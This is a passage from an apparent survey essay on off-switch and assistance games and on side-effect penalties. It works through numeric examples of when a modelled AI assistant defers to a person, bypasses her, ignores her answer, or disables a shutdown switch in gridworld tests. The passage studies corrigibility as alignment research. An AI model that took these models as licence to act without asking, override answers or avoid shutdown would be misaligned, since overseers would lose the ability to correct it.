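If uncertainty makes an assistant defer, a designer might try to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea by modeling a designer who builds an assistant for customers she has never met. She knows from market research how U varies across customers, and each customer gives the assistant a noisy indication of their own U. The designer can keep the assistant uncertain by programming it to treat these indications as noisier than they are.

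In their calculations, more uncertainty strengthened the assistant's incentive to defer. But the value to the customer was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and it fell when the designer added more uncertainty.

The table above shows why. Suppose the evidence justifies σ = 0.5 and the customer has β = 1. The assistant should act at once, which is worth 1 on average. If the designer sets σ to 2 instead, the assistant calculates that deferring gains 0.21 and waits for her decision. But waiting is worth only 0.77, because she sometimes stops an act that would have been good for her. If the evidence justifies σ = 2 and the designer sets it to 0.5, the assistant acts without waiting for her decision and loses a similar amount, 0.21.

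The loss was larger when the assistant had more acts to choose from. The person in this game can only approve or reject the act the assistant announces, so a good outcome still depends on the assistant picking a good act. Suppose one of ten possible acts is worth 10, the others are worth −10, and she has given a hint that is right 80% of the time. An assistant that follows the hint and then waits for approval earns 8 on average. One that ignores the hint and announces an act at random earns 1 on average, because she rejects nine out of ten. With only two possible acts, it would earn 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident assistant will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also expect it to become harder to keep oversight attractive as the assistant's decisions become more complex.

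### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

The second theorem assumes a normally distributed belief and one particular pattern of human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, consider both assumptions unrealistic and try to do without them. They model a person who makes the better choice with some probability and the worse choice otherwise. Since she has only two options, they can treat her as perfectly rational but sometimes wanting the exact opposite of what is good for her. The game then becomes a mixture of four simpler ones, depending on whether the act is good or bad and whether she chooses well or badly. She and the assistant want the same thing in the two games where she chooses well and are opponents in the other two.

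They reduce the assistant's decision to five numbers:

- p, the probability that the act is good;
- g, its average value if it is good;
- h, the average harm if it is bad;
- r₊, the probability that she chooses correctly when the act is good;
- r₋, the probability that she chooses correctly when it is bad.

Acting at once is worth p·g − (1 − p)·h. Waiting is worth p·r₊·g − (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·h. So acting at once is better than waiting when

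p·(1 − r₊)·g > (1 − p)·r₋·h

The left side is the value of the good acts she would wrongly stop, and the right side is the harm she would rightly prevent. (The published theorem has a misprint in the value of waiting, though its proof has the correct term. A corollary then leaves out a term, and read literally it would mean that no assistant ever has a reason to bypass anyone.)

In the garage, g is 10 and h is 30. Suppose the owner is equally reliable about junk and about letters. The more certain the assistant is that the box is junk, the more reliable she must be for it to ask her:

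| Probability that the box is junk | Deferring beats discarding if she is right more than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 57% of the time |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 97% |

Separating the two kinds of reliability also shows which mistakes matter. Suppose the box is 80% likely to be junk. An owner who never throws away letters but keeps 30% of her junk out of sentiment is worth asking, since waiting for her decision is worth 5.6 and discarding the box without asking is worth 2. If she instead approves every request without looking, waiting is also worth 2, so the assistant has no reason to bypass her, but asking doesn't protect the letters.

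Wängberg and colleagues claim that their five numbers are enough to decide whether the assistant should defer, for any belief and any pattern of error. But their formula multiplies the person's average reliability by the average value of the act, which is correct only if her reliability doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a good act is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, and she always allows the 9 and always stops the 1. She allows half of the good acts, so the formula gives ½ × 5 = 2.5, but the true value is ½ × 9 = 4.5. The noisily rational person is also more reliable when more is at stake. With μ = 1, σ = 1.5 and β = 1, the five numbers give Δ as about −0.10, so the assistant would bypass her. The exact figure is about +0.03, so it should defer. The original expression for Δ avoids this error because it averages π(U)·U over the whole belief.

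### When the announcement is itself news

The person in the off-switch game already knows what the act is worth, so the announcement gives her no new information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, considers a case where the assistant knows something that she doesn't, and asking carries a penalty. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to collapse. The grab would be worth 430 to the operator if the shelf were sound, but it is actually worth −840. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that something is wrong. By her estimate, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, so she would approve it.

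If she decides on that basis, asking is useless. The robot would lose 100 for interrupting her, she would say yes, and the stack would fall anyway. So the robot doesn't ask, even though it knows the grab is harmful. She would stop the grab if she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. In that case, asking is worthwhile for the robot as long as it believes there is at least a 12% chance (100/840) that she would want a hazardous grab stopped.

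A single encounter does not guarantee this understanding, but Tong finds that it can develop over repeated ones. By seeing accidents, the operator can learn that the robot's proposals are less safe than she thought. The robot can also ask even though she will ignore the question this time, because asking lowers her trust in its proposals and makes her more likely to step in the next time it asks.

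## Deference when the person knows less, or the agent does not value learning

Tong's warehouse operator has sound judgment but approves a disastrous grab because she can't see the broken bracket. The off-switch theorem assumes that she allows an act exactly when it is good for her, and a person can't reliably do that when the assistant has seen something relevant that she hasn't.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops only this assumption, giving each player a private observation of the situation. The assistant's prior is still correct, both players still receive the same payoff, and the person still makes the best choice she can with what she knows, including whatever she can infer from being asked. The assistant can still act at once, wait for her decision or switch itself off.

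### Deleting some files

A woman asks her assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes a script that is equally likely to suit only version 1.0 (legacy) or only version 2.0 (modern), and only the assistant knows which. Running the script has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Her system | Legacy script | Modern script |
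|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. With version 1.0, she would either gain 3 or lose 5, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she would either lose 1 or gain 5, so she approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the assistant instead runs legacy scripts without asking and asks only about modern ones, and she gives the same answers, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that no pair of plans does better. So an assistant to a fully rational person sometimes avoids the off switch. When it holds a legacy script, asking is worth −0.5, because she would refuse when the script works and approve when it doesn't. Acting is worth 1, so the incentive to defer is −1.5.

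If the assistant could tell her which script it had written, she would choose correctly every time, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues show more generally that if the assistant's observation adds nothing useful to hers, some optimal plan has the assistant always defer, even when neither of them knows the full situation. The original off-switch game is a special case of this result. If her observation adds nothing useful to the assistant's, some optimal plan has it never defer. When one player can report everything it has seen, the other knows at least as much, so an assistant that can tell her everything can always leave the decision to her.

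### What a little communication does

Better information and more messages never lower the payoff under the best plans, but they can lower deference. An appendix to the full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives an example in which the assistant sees one of three readings. Two are rare, each with probability p, and the third is common. The person sees one of four equally likely signals. Each entry in the table is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of the reading. A plan's expected payoff is the sum of the entries for the cases in which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

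| She sees | Rare reading A | Rare reading B | Common reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Signal 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Signal 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| Signal 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the best plan is always to ask. She approves only on signal 4, and the plan is worth 30/4 = 7.5. If the assistant can send her one of two messages, it does better by telling her which rare reading it has, asking her in those cases, and acting alone on the common reading. This plan is worth 39/4 = 9.75. If p is 1%, the assistant then asks only 2% of the time. With a third message it can report every reading, and always asking is best again, with a value of 10.25.

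The published example wrongly omits plans in which two readings share a message. If reading B and the common reading share one, the assistant can earn 9.75 by always asking, the same as by acting alone. Raising the entry of 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie in favor of acting alone (9.875 against 9.75). Always asking is still the best plan when there are no messages, so the conclusion still holds.

Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, she sees either the first digit of her version number or all of it. When she sees only the first digit, the assistant always asks and the payoff averages 1. When she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of script without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. With the extra digit, the pair can run the script in every case except the one that loses 5, but only if the assistant sometimes acts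 without asking.

Conversely, a bug-fixing assistant can defer less when it has less information. If it can tell whether a programmer's code has few, some or many bugs, it asks her when there are few or some. If it can't tell some from many, it asks her only when there are few.

### Does private information matter in practice?

When someone hires help, the two usually know different things. Garber and colleagues add that the machines people most worry about being able to switch off would probably have more sensors and faster computation than the people overseeing them.

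A defender can reply that the assistant in these examples avoids the switch for the person's own good, since the woman with the files gets a payoff of 1.75 instead of 1. Garber and colleagues answer that this is reassuring only if the payoff captures everything she cares about, and the usual ways of writing payoffs often can't.

Another reply is that a real assistant isn't limited to two possible messages. It can write a paragraph explaining what it has found, and full disclosure restores deference. This seems to me the better reply for simple cases such as the files, where one sentence would be enough. It gets weaker as the number of relevant facts grows, because she has to read and understand them.

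Finding the best pair of plans is also NP-complete, so a real person and agent may not find it. That doesn't change the result in the file example, since a woman who infers nothing from being asked gives the same answers. But Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples resemble common situations, and they assume a single round in which asking carries no penalty.

### An agent that would rather not look

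The assistant with the script would take any free information. Neth (2025) questions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* whether an artificial agent must do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared the incentive to defer with Good's theorem on free evidence. That theorem covers an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that an artificial agent must meet either condition.

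Some decision rules give an agent reasons to avoid free evidence. One is risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Rules for agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number can have the same effect.

Suppose an assistant values a gamble by starting with the value of the worst outcome, then adding each increase in value to the next better outcome, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. It finds a box that is equally likely to hold junk or letters. Discarding junk is worth 4, discarding letters is worth −10, and keeping the box is worth 0. The assistant can check a free label that is right 90% of the time.

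- Discarding without looking is worth −10 + 0.5² × 14 = −6.5, so without the label it keeps the box.
- If it looks and the label reads "junk", discarding is worth −10 + 0.9² × 14 = 1.34, so it discards the box.
- Before it looks, that plan offers a 5% chance of −10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 45% chance of 4. Its value is −10 + 0.95² × 10 + 0.45² × 4, or about −0.17.

So the assistant prefers not to look, because it can foresee that the label might lead it to take a risk it currently rejects. An expected-utility maximizer would look, because it values the same plan at 1.3.

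Refusing to look is harmless here because the assistant keeps the box. Now suppose the option with the certain payoff is irreversible. The assistant can sell a painting today at a fixed price. Keeping it is equally likely to prove worth 4 more than that price or 10 less. An expert's free opinion is right 90% of the time. The numbers are the same as in the box example, so the assistant sells at once without hearing the opinion.

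An agent can also refuse evidence because it is unsure whether it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general, and a physical machine can always malfunction. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would know this about itself. If an agent has any nonzero chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it maximizes expected utility by refusing to learn.

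Strictly speaking, the failure condition applies to every machine that has to update on complicated evidence, since none can be sure of doing so perfectly. People may also want assistants that share their dislike of risk.

The defender has a good reply for the basic off-switch game. If the person never errs and her answer is final, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off for every value of U, not only on average. This holds for a risk-averse agent too, and the agent doesn't have to update its beliefs because it just does what she decides. Avoiding information becomes a problem when her answer might mislead, or when the agent can still decide what to do after hearing it.

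### Answers that mislead

Neth's other objection, about misleading answers, applies even to an agent that satisfies all of Good's conditions. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, which gives a 90% chance that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice always answers truthfully.

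Now suppose there is a small probability ε that her answer is the opposite of the truth. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying, or she may be deceiving herself. Writing U⁺ for gains and U⁻ for losses as before, asking is worth

(1 − ε)·E[U⁺] − ε·E[U⁻]

and booking outright is worth E[U⁺] − E[U⁻]. When booking outright beats doing nothing, Rob asks only while

ε < E[U⁻] / (E[U⁺] + E[U⁻])

For the hotel this is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The threshold falls quickly as Rob becomes more confident:

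| Value of the hotel, spread evenly | Book at once | Ask, if answers are always true | Highest ε at which Rob asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Good's theorem still holds in this example. If ε is 2%, asking and then obeying Alice is worth about 39.7. Asking and then deciding freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel even if she said no. After a "no" there is still a 16% chance that she wants it, and booking is worth 2.8 on average. Rob loses nothing by asking, but only because it will ignore her answer. Neth concludes that valuing information is different from deferring to a person, and that the off-switch model conflates the two.

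Misleading answers are common, so their rate can easily exceed 1.2%. Repeating the question can reduce errors from mishearing, but not from lies or self-deception. If Rob mishears 5% of the time and each mishearing is independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to about 0.7%, which makes asking worthwhile again if Alice doesn't mind the repetition.

The defender can also point out that the model gives Alice the same error rate whatever is at stake, whereas a noisily rational person seldom gets important questions wrong. If Rob's prior is correct, Rob is right not to ask, because obeying Alice's answer at ε = 2% would lose her about 0.3 on average.

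Neth accepts that Rob behaves rationally given its beliefs, but notes that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right objective. If deference depends on the prior, they have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably as hard. One example, borrowed from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Suppose Rob gives the plan a 90% chance of being worth 45 and a 10% chance of losing 200. The threshold is then 33%, so Rob asks unless her answers are very unreliable. If Rob puts the loss at only 5, the threshold is 1.2% again and it may go ahead without asking her.

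A person can also give an order without first being asked a question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) extends the usual model by letting her ask the agent to shut down before it decides whether to tamper with the button. Her request is a credible signal about what will happen if it carries on. The paper also argues that an agent that cares about respecting her preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it dodges an order. This helps against carelessness and mishearing. In Rob's case, though, an order is only further evidence about what Alice wants, and a confident enough prior can still outweigh it.

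Neth accepts that assistants might almost always defer, but replies that one failure could be catastrophic and that nobody has shown failures to be rare. The threshold formula partly answers the worry about catastrophe, because a large possible loss raises the threshold if the assistant weighs it properly. But it doesn't provide a guarantee, which would require assuming agents and people more orderly than real ones, or accepting a weaker theorem.

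### Learning what she wants from her choices

So far the assistant has started with a belief about U. A real assistant has to form that belief from data, usually a record of which options people preferred. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model this step in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In a signaling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other reads it and acts. Here the person knows her own tastes, and her message is a list of choices. For the amount of butter in a risotto, she might report that she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, and 7 to 5.

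The assistant fits a probability distribution over utility functions to her choices. It then considers a new recipe against the one she uses now, and can make it, do nothing, or propose it and let her decide. Suppose its estimate of how much better the new recipe is has mean m and standard deviation s. She compares the two recipes with some random error, whose size is σ for each recipe. Benavoli and colleagues' result for the value of deferring then reduces to

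Δ = m·Φ(m/k) + (s²/k)·φ(m/k) − max(m, 0), where k = √(s² + 2σ²)

Φ and φ are the normal distribution and density from the off-switch game. If the assistant is certain, s is 0, so the middle term disappears and Δ can't be positive. With m = 1 and σ = 1, Δ is −0.24 at s = 0, −0.20 at s = 0.5 and 0.26 at s = 2. As in the original game, the assistant defers to a person who sometimes errs only if it is uncertain, and a little uncertainty isn't enough.

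Many machine-learning models return a single best estimate. In each of 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it and had four kinds of learner decide whether to defer. The learner with a single best estimate never deferred. The other three, which approximated the whole distribution over possible utility functions in different ways, all deferred in some cases and made broadly similar decisions.

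The condition under which deference fails is therefore easy to meet by accident, but a designer can fix it by using a model that tracks its uncertainty, even roughly. However, the proofs assume that both players know the correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications. Also, an assistant with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfect chooser if it is penalized for sending messages, because deferring would otherwise only tie with not deferring. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalize an assistant for communicating.

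Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), proves that a person with consistent values can look to an assistant like someone who makes mistakes if she has to choose between options she can't rank. This can happen when developers of language models collect preferences, because they commonly show a person two answers and require her to pick the better one. If one answer is kinder, the other is more accurate, and she cares about both, she may be unable to rank them and pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant with a single best estimate of her utility would then have a reason to bypass her.

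The obvious remedy is to let her say that she can't choose and have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. Benavoli and colleagues expect that this would also make the assistant defer more often, since several functions are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove it.

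## Option preservation with and without a side-effect penalty

The garage assistant phones before throwing out a box only because it expects a useful answer. A designer can also get careful behavior more directly by adding a side-effect penalty, a term in the agent's objective that lowers its score for reducing what can still be achieved. If the argument for assistance games is right, the penalty is unnecessary, because an assistant that expects to learn more already acts as if it had one. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives the objective that such an assistant maximizes, and that objective includes a penalty.

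### When the person says later what she wants

In the delayed-specification assistance game, the assistant starts with a prior over reward functions, and at a random step t, the person tells it the full true reward function. Until then, it learns nothing about her goal, and its actions don't affect when she reveals it. An Uber driver between fares is in roughly this position. He doesn't know the next route, so he waits where he can quickly pick up many likely customers.

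Once the assistant knows the true reward function R, it follows the best plan for R. Write V*(s; R) for the total discounted reward that this plan earns from state s. If she speaks at step t, the assistant's total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV*(sₜ; R)

The assistant has to average this over its prior. Before step t it sees nothing that depends on R, so it can average the rewards state by state, as in Ramachandran and Amir's proof. Let R̄(s) be the average reward in state s, and let V̄(s) be the average of V*(s; R) over the possible goals. The assistant then maximizes the expected value, over t and any chance events in the world, of

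[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁)] + γᵗV̄(sₜ)

The bracket is what a robot with the average rewards would maximize. The last term is new. For each possible goal it takes the best the assistant could do for that goal, and only then averages. A state from which the assistant can serve many goals therefore scores well, even if no single plan would serve them all. (The published theorem writes this term with a rescaled quantity called POWER, which leaves out the reward of the present state.)

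Suppose a woman is abroad and her assistant looks after her garden, which has a patch of wildflowers. The assistant can mow the patch into a lawn, but the flowers will never grow back. The assistant thinks she is equally likely to gain or lose 1 point for each week she has a lawn there. With a discount factor of 0.99 per week, a point a week forever adds up to 100. Selling the hay to a neighbor would add 2 points, but the neighbor will buy it only this week.

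The average reward of a lawn is zero, so on the bracket alone the assistant should mow and take the 2 points. But if the lawn is already there when she says what she wants, it is worth 100 or −100 from then on, which averages to 0. If the flowers are still there, the assistant can mow then, one week late, for 99, or leave them for 0, which averages to 49.5. How much this matters today depends on how long she takes to speak:

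| Average wait until she speaks | Average discount on the last term | Value today of keeping the flowers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 0.91 | 45.0 |
| 100 weeks | 0.50 | 24.6 |
| 1,000 weeks | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 weeks | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The assistant refuses the hay money unless it expects to wait more than about 2,350 weeks, or 45 years. As the expected wait grows without limit, the last term approaches zero and only the average reward matters.

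### The penalty inside the objective

If she has the same chance p of speaking at every step, the problem gets simpler. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that the assistant's best plan before she speaks is also the best plan for an ordinary agent that receives, at each step i,

R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) × [V̄(sᵢ′) − V̄(sᵢ)]

and discounts the future by (1 − p)γ. Here sᵢ′ is the state the world would have been in at step i if the assistant had followed some fixed comparison plan, such as doing nothing. The bracket is the average attainable value that its acts have destroyed, so the formula contains a side-effect penalty that nobody added.

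At each step, she stays silent with probability 1 − p, in which case the average reward counts, or speaks with probability p, in which case the attainable value counts. Dividing both terms by 1 − p gives the attainable value its weight of p/(1 − p), the odds that she speaks at that step. Subtracting V̄(sᵢ′) doesn't change which plan is best, because it is the same whatever the assistant does.

In the garden example, a 1% chance per week gives a weight of 1/99. Mowing destroys 49.5 points of attainable value, so the penalty is 49.5/99, or half a point, for each week without the flowers. Discounted by 0.99 × 0.99 per week, these penalties add up to 24.6, the figure in the table.

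This form is also easier to compute, because planning with a fixed reward function is tractable. Planning with a hidden goal is PSPACE-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for it. But the designer still needs the best attainable value for every plausible goal, and can compute these values only in small worlds.

The paper concedes that the person in this model is much simpler than a real one, because she says nothing for a while and then everything at once. The assumption that she speaks on her own schedule matters more, because real assistants can affect when and whether people correct them. The paper warns that an agent that maximizes what it can attain might prevent people from correcting it, or travel too far away for them to reach it. The model assumes that neither can happen.

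### Attainable utility preservation

Three years earlier, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had proposed a penalty that a designer adds on purpose. They called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent takes the designer's reward R, which may be wrong, and subtracts a charge:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The sums run over a set of auxiliary goals that the designer supplies. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each goal. The denominator makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

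The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the true one. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the true one too. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli found that five randomly drawn goals were enough to make the agent avoid the side effect in a small gridworld, a simulated room divided into squares.

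Suppose that in the garden, one auxiliary goal gives a point for each week with a lawn and another gives a point for each week with flowers. Mowing raises the points the agent can earn under the first goal from 98 to 99 and lowers those under the second from 100 to 1. The two changes add up to 100, and the original values add up to 198, so the penalty is about 0.505λ. The agent mows for the hay money if λ is below 3.96 and leaves the flowers if it is above.

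Both methods protect the patch, but they get there differently:

| | Delayed-specification game | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in the average | Those in the prior, by probability | Any set the designer picks, including random ones |
| Gains in what the agent can achieve | Count in its favor | Count against it, like losses |
| Weight | p/(1 − p), the odds that she speaks now | λ, which the designer chooses |
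| Point of comparison | Any fixed plan, with the same result | Doing nothing from the present state |

AUP penalizes gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses because an agent that can earn nothing while it is off keeps more of its abilities by avoiding shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would never discourage that. The rule also penalizes gains that nobody would mind, such as an assistant becoming better able to do what people want. If the garden assistant repaired a derelict greenhouse, the repair would count in its favor in the delayed game, but AUP would penalize it as damage.

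Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested this in a gridworld where the agent is shut down unless it disables a switch within the first two steps. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch. An agent that was penalized for all changes and compared outcomes nine steps ahead did not disable it. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, because staying on for one more step is a small change. The delayed game doesn't need the rule because its assistant can't stop the person from speaking. A richer assistance game would have to rely on the assistant's incentive to defer, which holds only under certain conditions.

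AUP's behavior depends on its point of comparison. In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. An agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which removed the difference it was being penalized for. AUP avoids this by comparing each act with doing nothing from the present state. Another variant, which used the starting state for comparison, blocked a pallet that was already moving through the room. The delayed game has neither problem because the comparison term cancels out.

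The penalty's weight, λ, is harder to defend. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three weaknesses of the original method: the designer needs the value functions for the auxiliary goals, there is no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety, and there is no formal guarantee on how often the agent will do harm. The 2019 paper suggests lowering λ until the agent does something useful. It also loosely interprets λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be, whereas the weight in the delayed game depends on how soon the correction will come. The two can conflict. If a reward function is badly wrong and nobody will ever correct it, λ should be large under the first interpretation, but the weight in the game is zero.

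If λ is too large, the agent may never finish its task. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal was worth 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of the auxiliary goals. This made the fraction in the formula 1, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

### Does the penalty do well at the assistance game?

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested how well AUP scores by the delayed game's own standard, and they acknowledge that they did not show it solves the game. In each of two gridworlds, an agent had to reach a goal square. In one, the direct route pushes a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In the other, the direct route runs into a person walking back and forth. The agents didn't know the true goal. The score was the true reward over the first ten steps, plus the best that anyone could still achieve under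 the true goal from the resulting state.

In the crate world, AUP beat an agent that maximized only the given reward on 780 of 1,000 random goals, with a median advantage of about 10 points. In the world with the walking person, it won on 493, and the median difference was slightly below zero. The paper doesn't explain why the results differ, and the second result gives little support to the idea that AUP protects arbitrary goals everywhere.

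The paper also tests a hand-written goal that gives a reward of 1 for being on the goal square and −2 for the side effect. AUP won by 472 points in the crate world and by 495 in the other, which is about what losing 2 points per step indefinitely adds up to at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. As the paper points out, AUP was designed to pass these cases. A more informative test used the exact negative of that goal, which made the side effect desirable, and AUP lost by only 2 points and 20 points. An agent that leaves the crate where it is can still push it into the corner later, but can't get it out afterward.

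Removing the absolute value from the penalty didn't change the agent's behavior in either world, even though the resulting variant, as printed, penalizes gains and rewards losses, the opposite of what the delayed game would do. These two worlds therefore can't show which treatment of gains and losses is right.

### Charging for an action instead of a plan

Because AUP puts the penalty into the reward, the agent adds up all the charges that a plan will incur before it begins. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who wanted an agent that starts a job and pauses partway, moved the penalty out of the reward. Their agent works out the value Q(s, a) of each act as if there were no penalty, and subtracts the charge only when it chooses what to do next:

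choose the act a that maximizes Q(s, a) − λ × E[max(Q(s, ∅; R) − Q(s, a; R), 0)]

The average E runs over the agent's current beliefs about the reward R, and the charge covers only losses.

Suppose a cook wants either cake or avocado toast, with equal probability, and the right one is worth 10 points. Both start from dough, and each step of delay takes 2% off the value. Baking a cake now is worth 5 points on average, but it uses up the dough. If the cook wants toast, the agent can then earn nothing instead of 9.8 points. With a 50% chance of toast, the average loss is 4.9 points.

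With the penalty inside the reward, no value of λ makes the agent prepare the dough and stop. Making dough and then cake is worthwhile only if 5 − 4.9λ is positive, which means λ must be below 1.02. In that case the agent makes the dough and goes straight on to the cake, but if λ is above 1.02, it has no reason to start.

With the penalty applied at the moment of choice, the agent first compares making dough, worth 4.9, with waiting, worth 4.8. Neither incurs a penalty, so it makes the dough. It then compares baking the cake, worth 5 − 4.9λ, with waiting, worth 4.9, and waits if λ is above about 0.02.

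Krasheninnikov and colleagues observed option-preserving behavior in a simulated kitchen where cooking is irreversible. When the agent's beliefs covered only cake and toast in roughly equal measure, it made dough and stopped. When they also allowed for someone who wanted pasta, which needs plain flour, it left the flour alone. If the reward for toast was much larger than the reward for cake, the agent sometimes made toast without waiting. The agent could also be too cautious. In one run, one of the methods for combining conflicting reward estimates left it with about a 22% chance that cake was actively unwanted, and it did not bake, although both of its sources of evidence favored cake.

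The agent in these experiments stops and holds the dough because baking would rule out toast. It doesn't ask the cook anything or know that an answer is coming, and it would keep holding the dough if the cook never came back. Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose this approximation because the available methods for solving the full problem were computationally demanding and worked only where option value didn't matter. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* has since presented the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated form of the game, though that is still far from planning in a real kitchen.

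### Starting the shared steps without a penalty

An assistant that plans for a person's answer to its question can also preserve options without a side-effect penalty weight λ. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of building an agent that learns what to do from people. In reward learning, the agent collects feedback, fits a reward function to it, and then acts to maximize that function. In assistance, a single policy both learns and acts, so the agent can act, ask a question, and then act again.

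In one example, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and she isn't around to ask. The robot makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she is available. An agent that must finish learning before it acts can't do this, because the plan requires acting both before and after asking.

To put numbers on it, suppose the right filling is worth 10 points and a wrong one 4, the three are equally likely, and each hour before the pie is ready loses 1 point. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking take another. If she is back in an hour, the options are:

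- guess the filling now, and have a pie in two hours worth 6 − 2 = 4 on average;
- wait for her answer before starting, and have the right pie in three hours, worth 7;
- make the crust, then ask, and have the right pie in two hours, worth 8.

If she is away for eight hours, the third option is worth 10 − 9 = 1, and the robot should guess. It guesses instead of waiting whenever she will be gone for more than five hours. The agent with the action-level penalty can't make this calculation because it has no estimate of when she will return.

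Shah and colleagues also show that an assistant can wait to ask a question until the answer matters. Suppose some of the apples may have worms, and the robot doesn't know whether the user wants wormy apples in the compost or in the trash. The assistant asks only if it finds worms, whereas a robot that learns before acting has to decide at the start whether to ask, when there may be none. *AssistanceZero* later made a similar case against the usual practice of training chat assistants on people's ratings of their answers, arguing that an assistance game accounts for both the back-and-forth with the user and the uncertainty about her goal.

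### Which caution lasts

The delayed-specification assistant's caution depends on its beliefs. In the garden, if she takes 100 weeks on average to say what she wants, the assistant keeps the flowers only while it thinks there is less than a 65% chance that she wants a lawn. Above that, a lawn she would enjoy in the meantime is worth more than the chance to avoid a mistake. If the average wait is 10 weeks, the limit rises to about 90%.

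If those probabilities are accurate, this is what she would want. But if the assistant is 95% sure and wrong, it mows the flowers, and the last term in its objective doesn't stop it. The same happens if the prior leaves out people who like wildflowers. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the prior is hard to specify, and they find existing penalties appealing because they are fairly insensitive to it. AUP's auxiliary goals don't have to come from anyone's beliefs about the garden, and they don't change as the agent becomes more certain.

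However, the penalty stays the same size while the reward for mowing grows with the agent's confidence. At 95% confidence, the agent expects 89 points from the lawn and 2 from the hay, so λ would have to be above 180 to protect the flowers. With λ that high, the agent would also refuse to mow when she phoned and told it to, unless the designer had made obeying her worth more than 91 points. A penalty large enough to stop the agent from acting on a confident mistake also stops it from following a correct instruction, because the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases.

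Krasheninnikov and colleagues' penalty is explicit, but it can stop protecting options as the agent learns because it averages over the agent's current beliefs. When every plausible goal called for cake, the agent baked the cake and stopped protecting the flour for pasta. An explicit penalty outlasts learning only if the designer keeps its goals fixed, which means deciding in advance which changes the agent will always be penalized for making, even when the person asks for them.

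## Whose options an uncertain assistant keeps open

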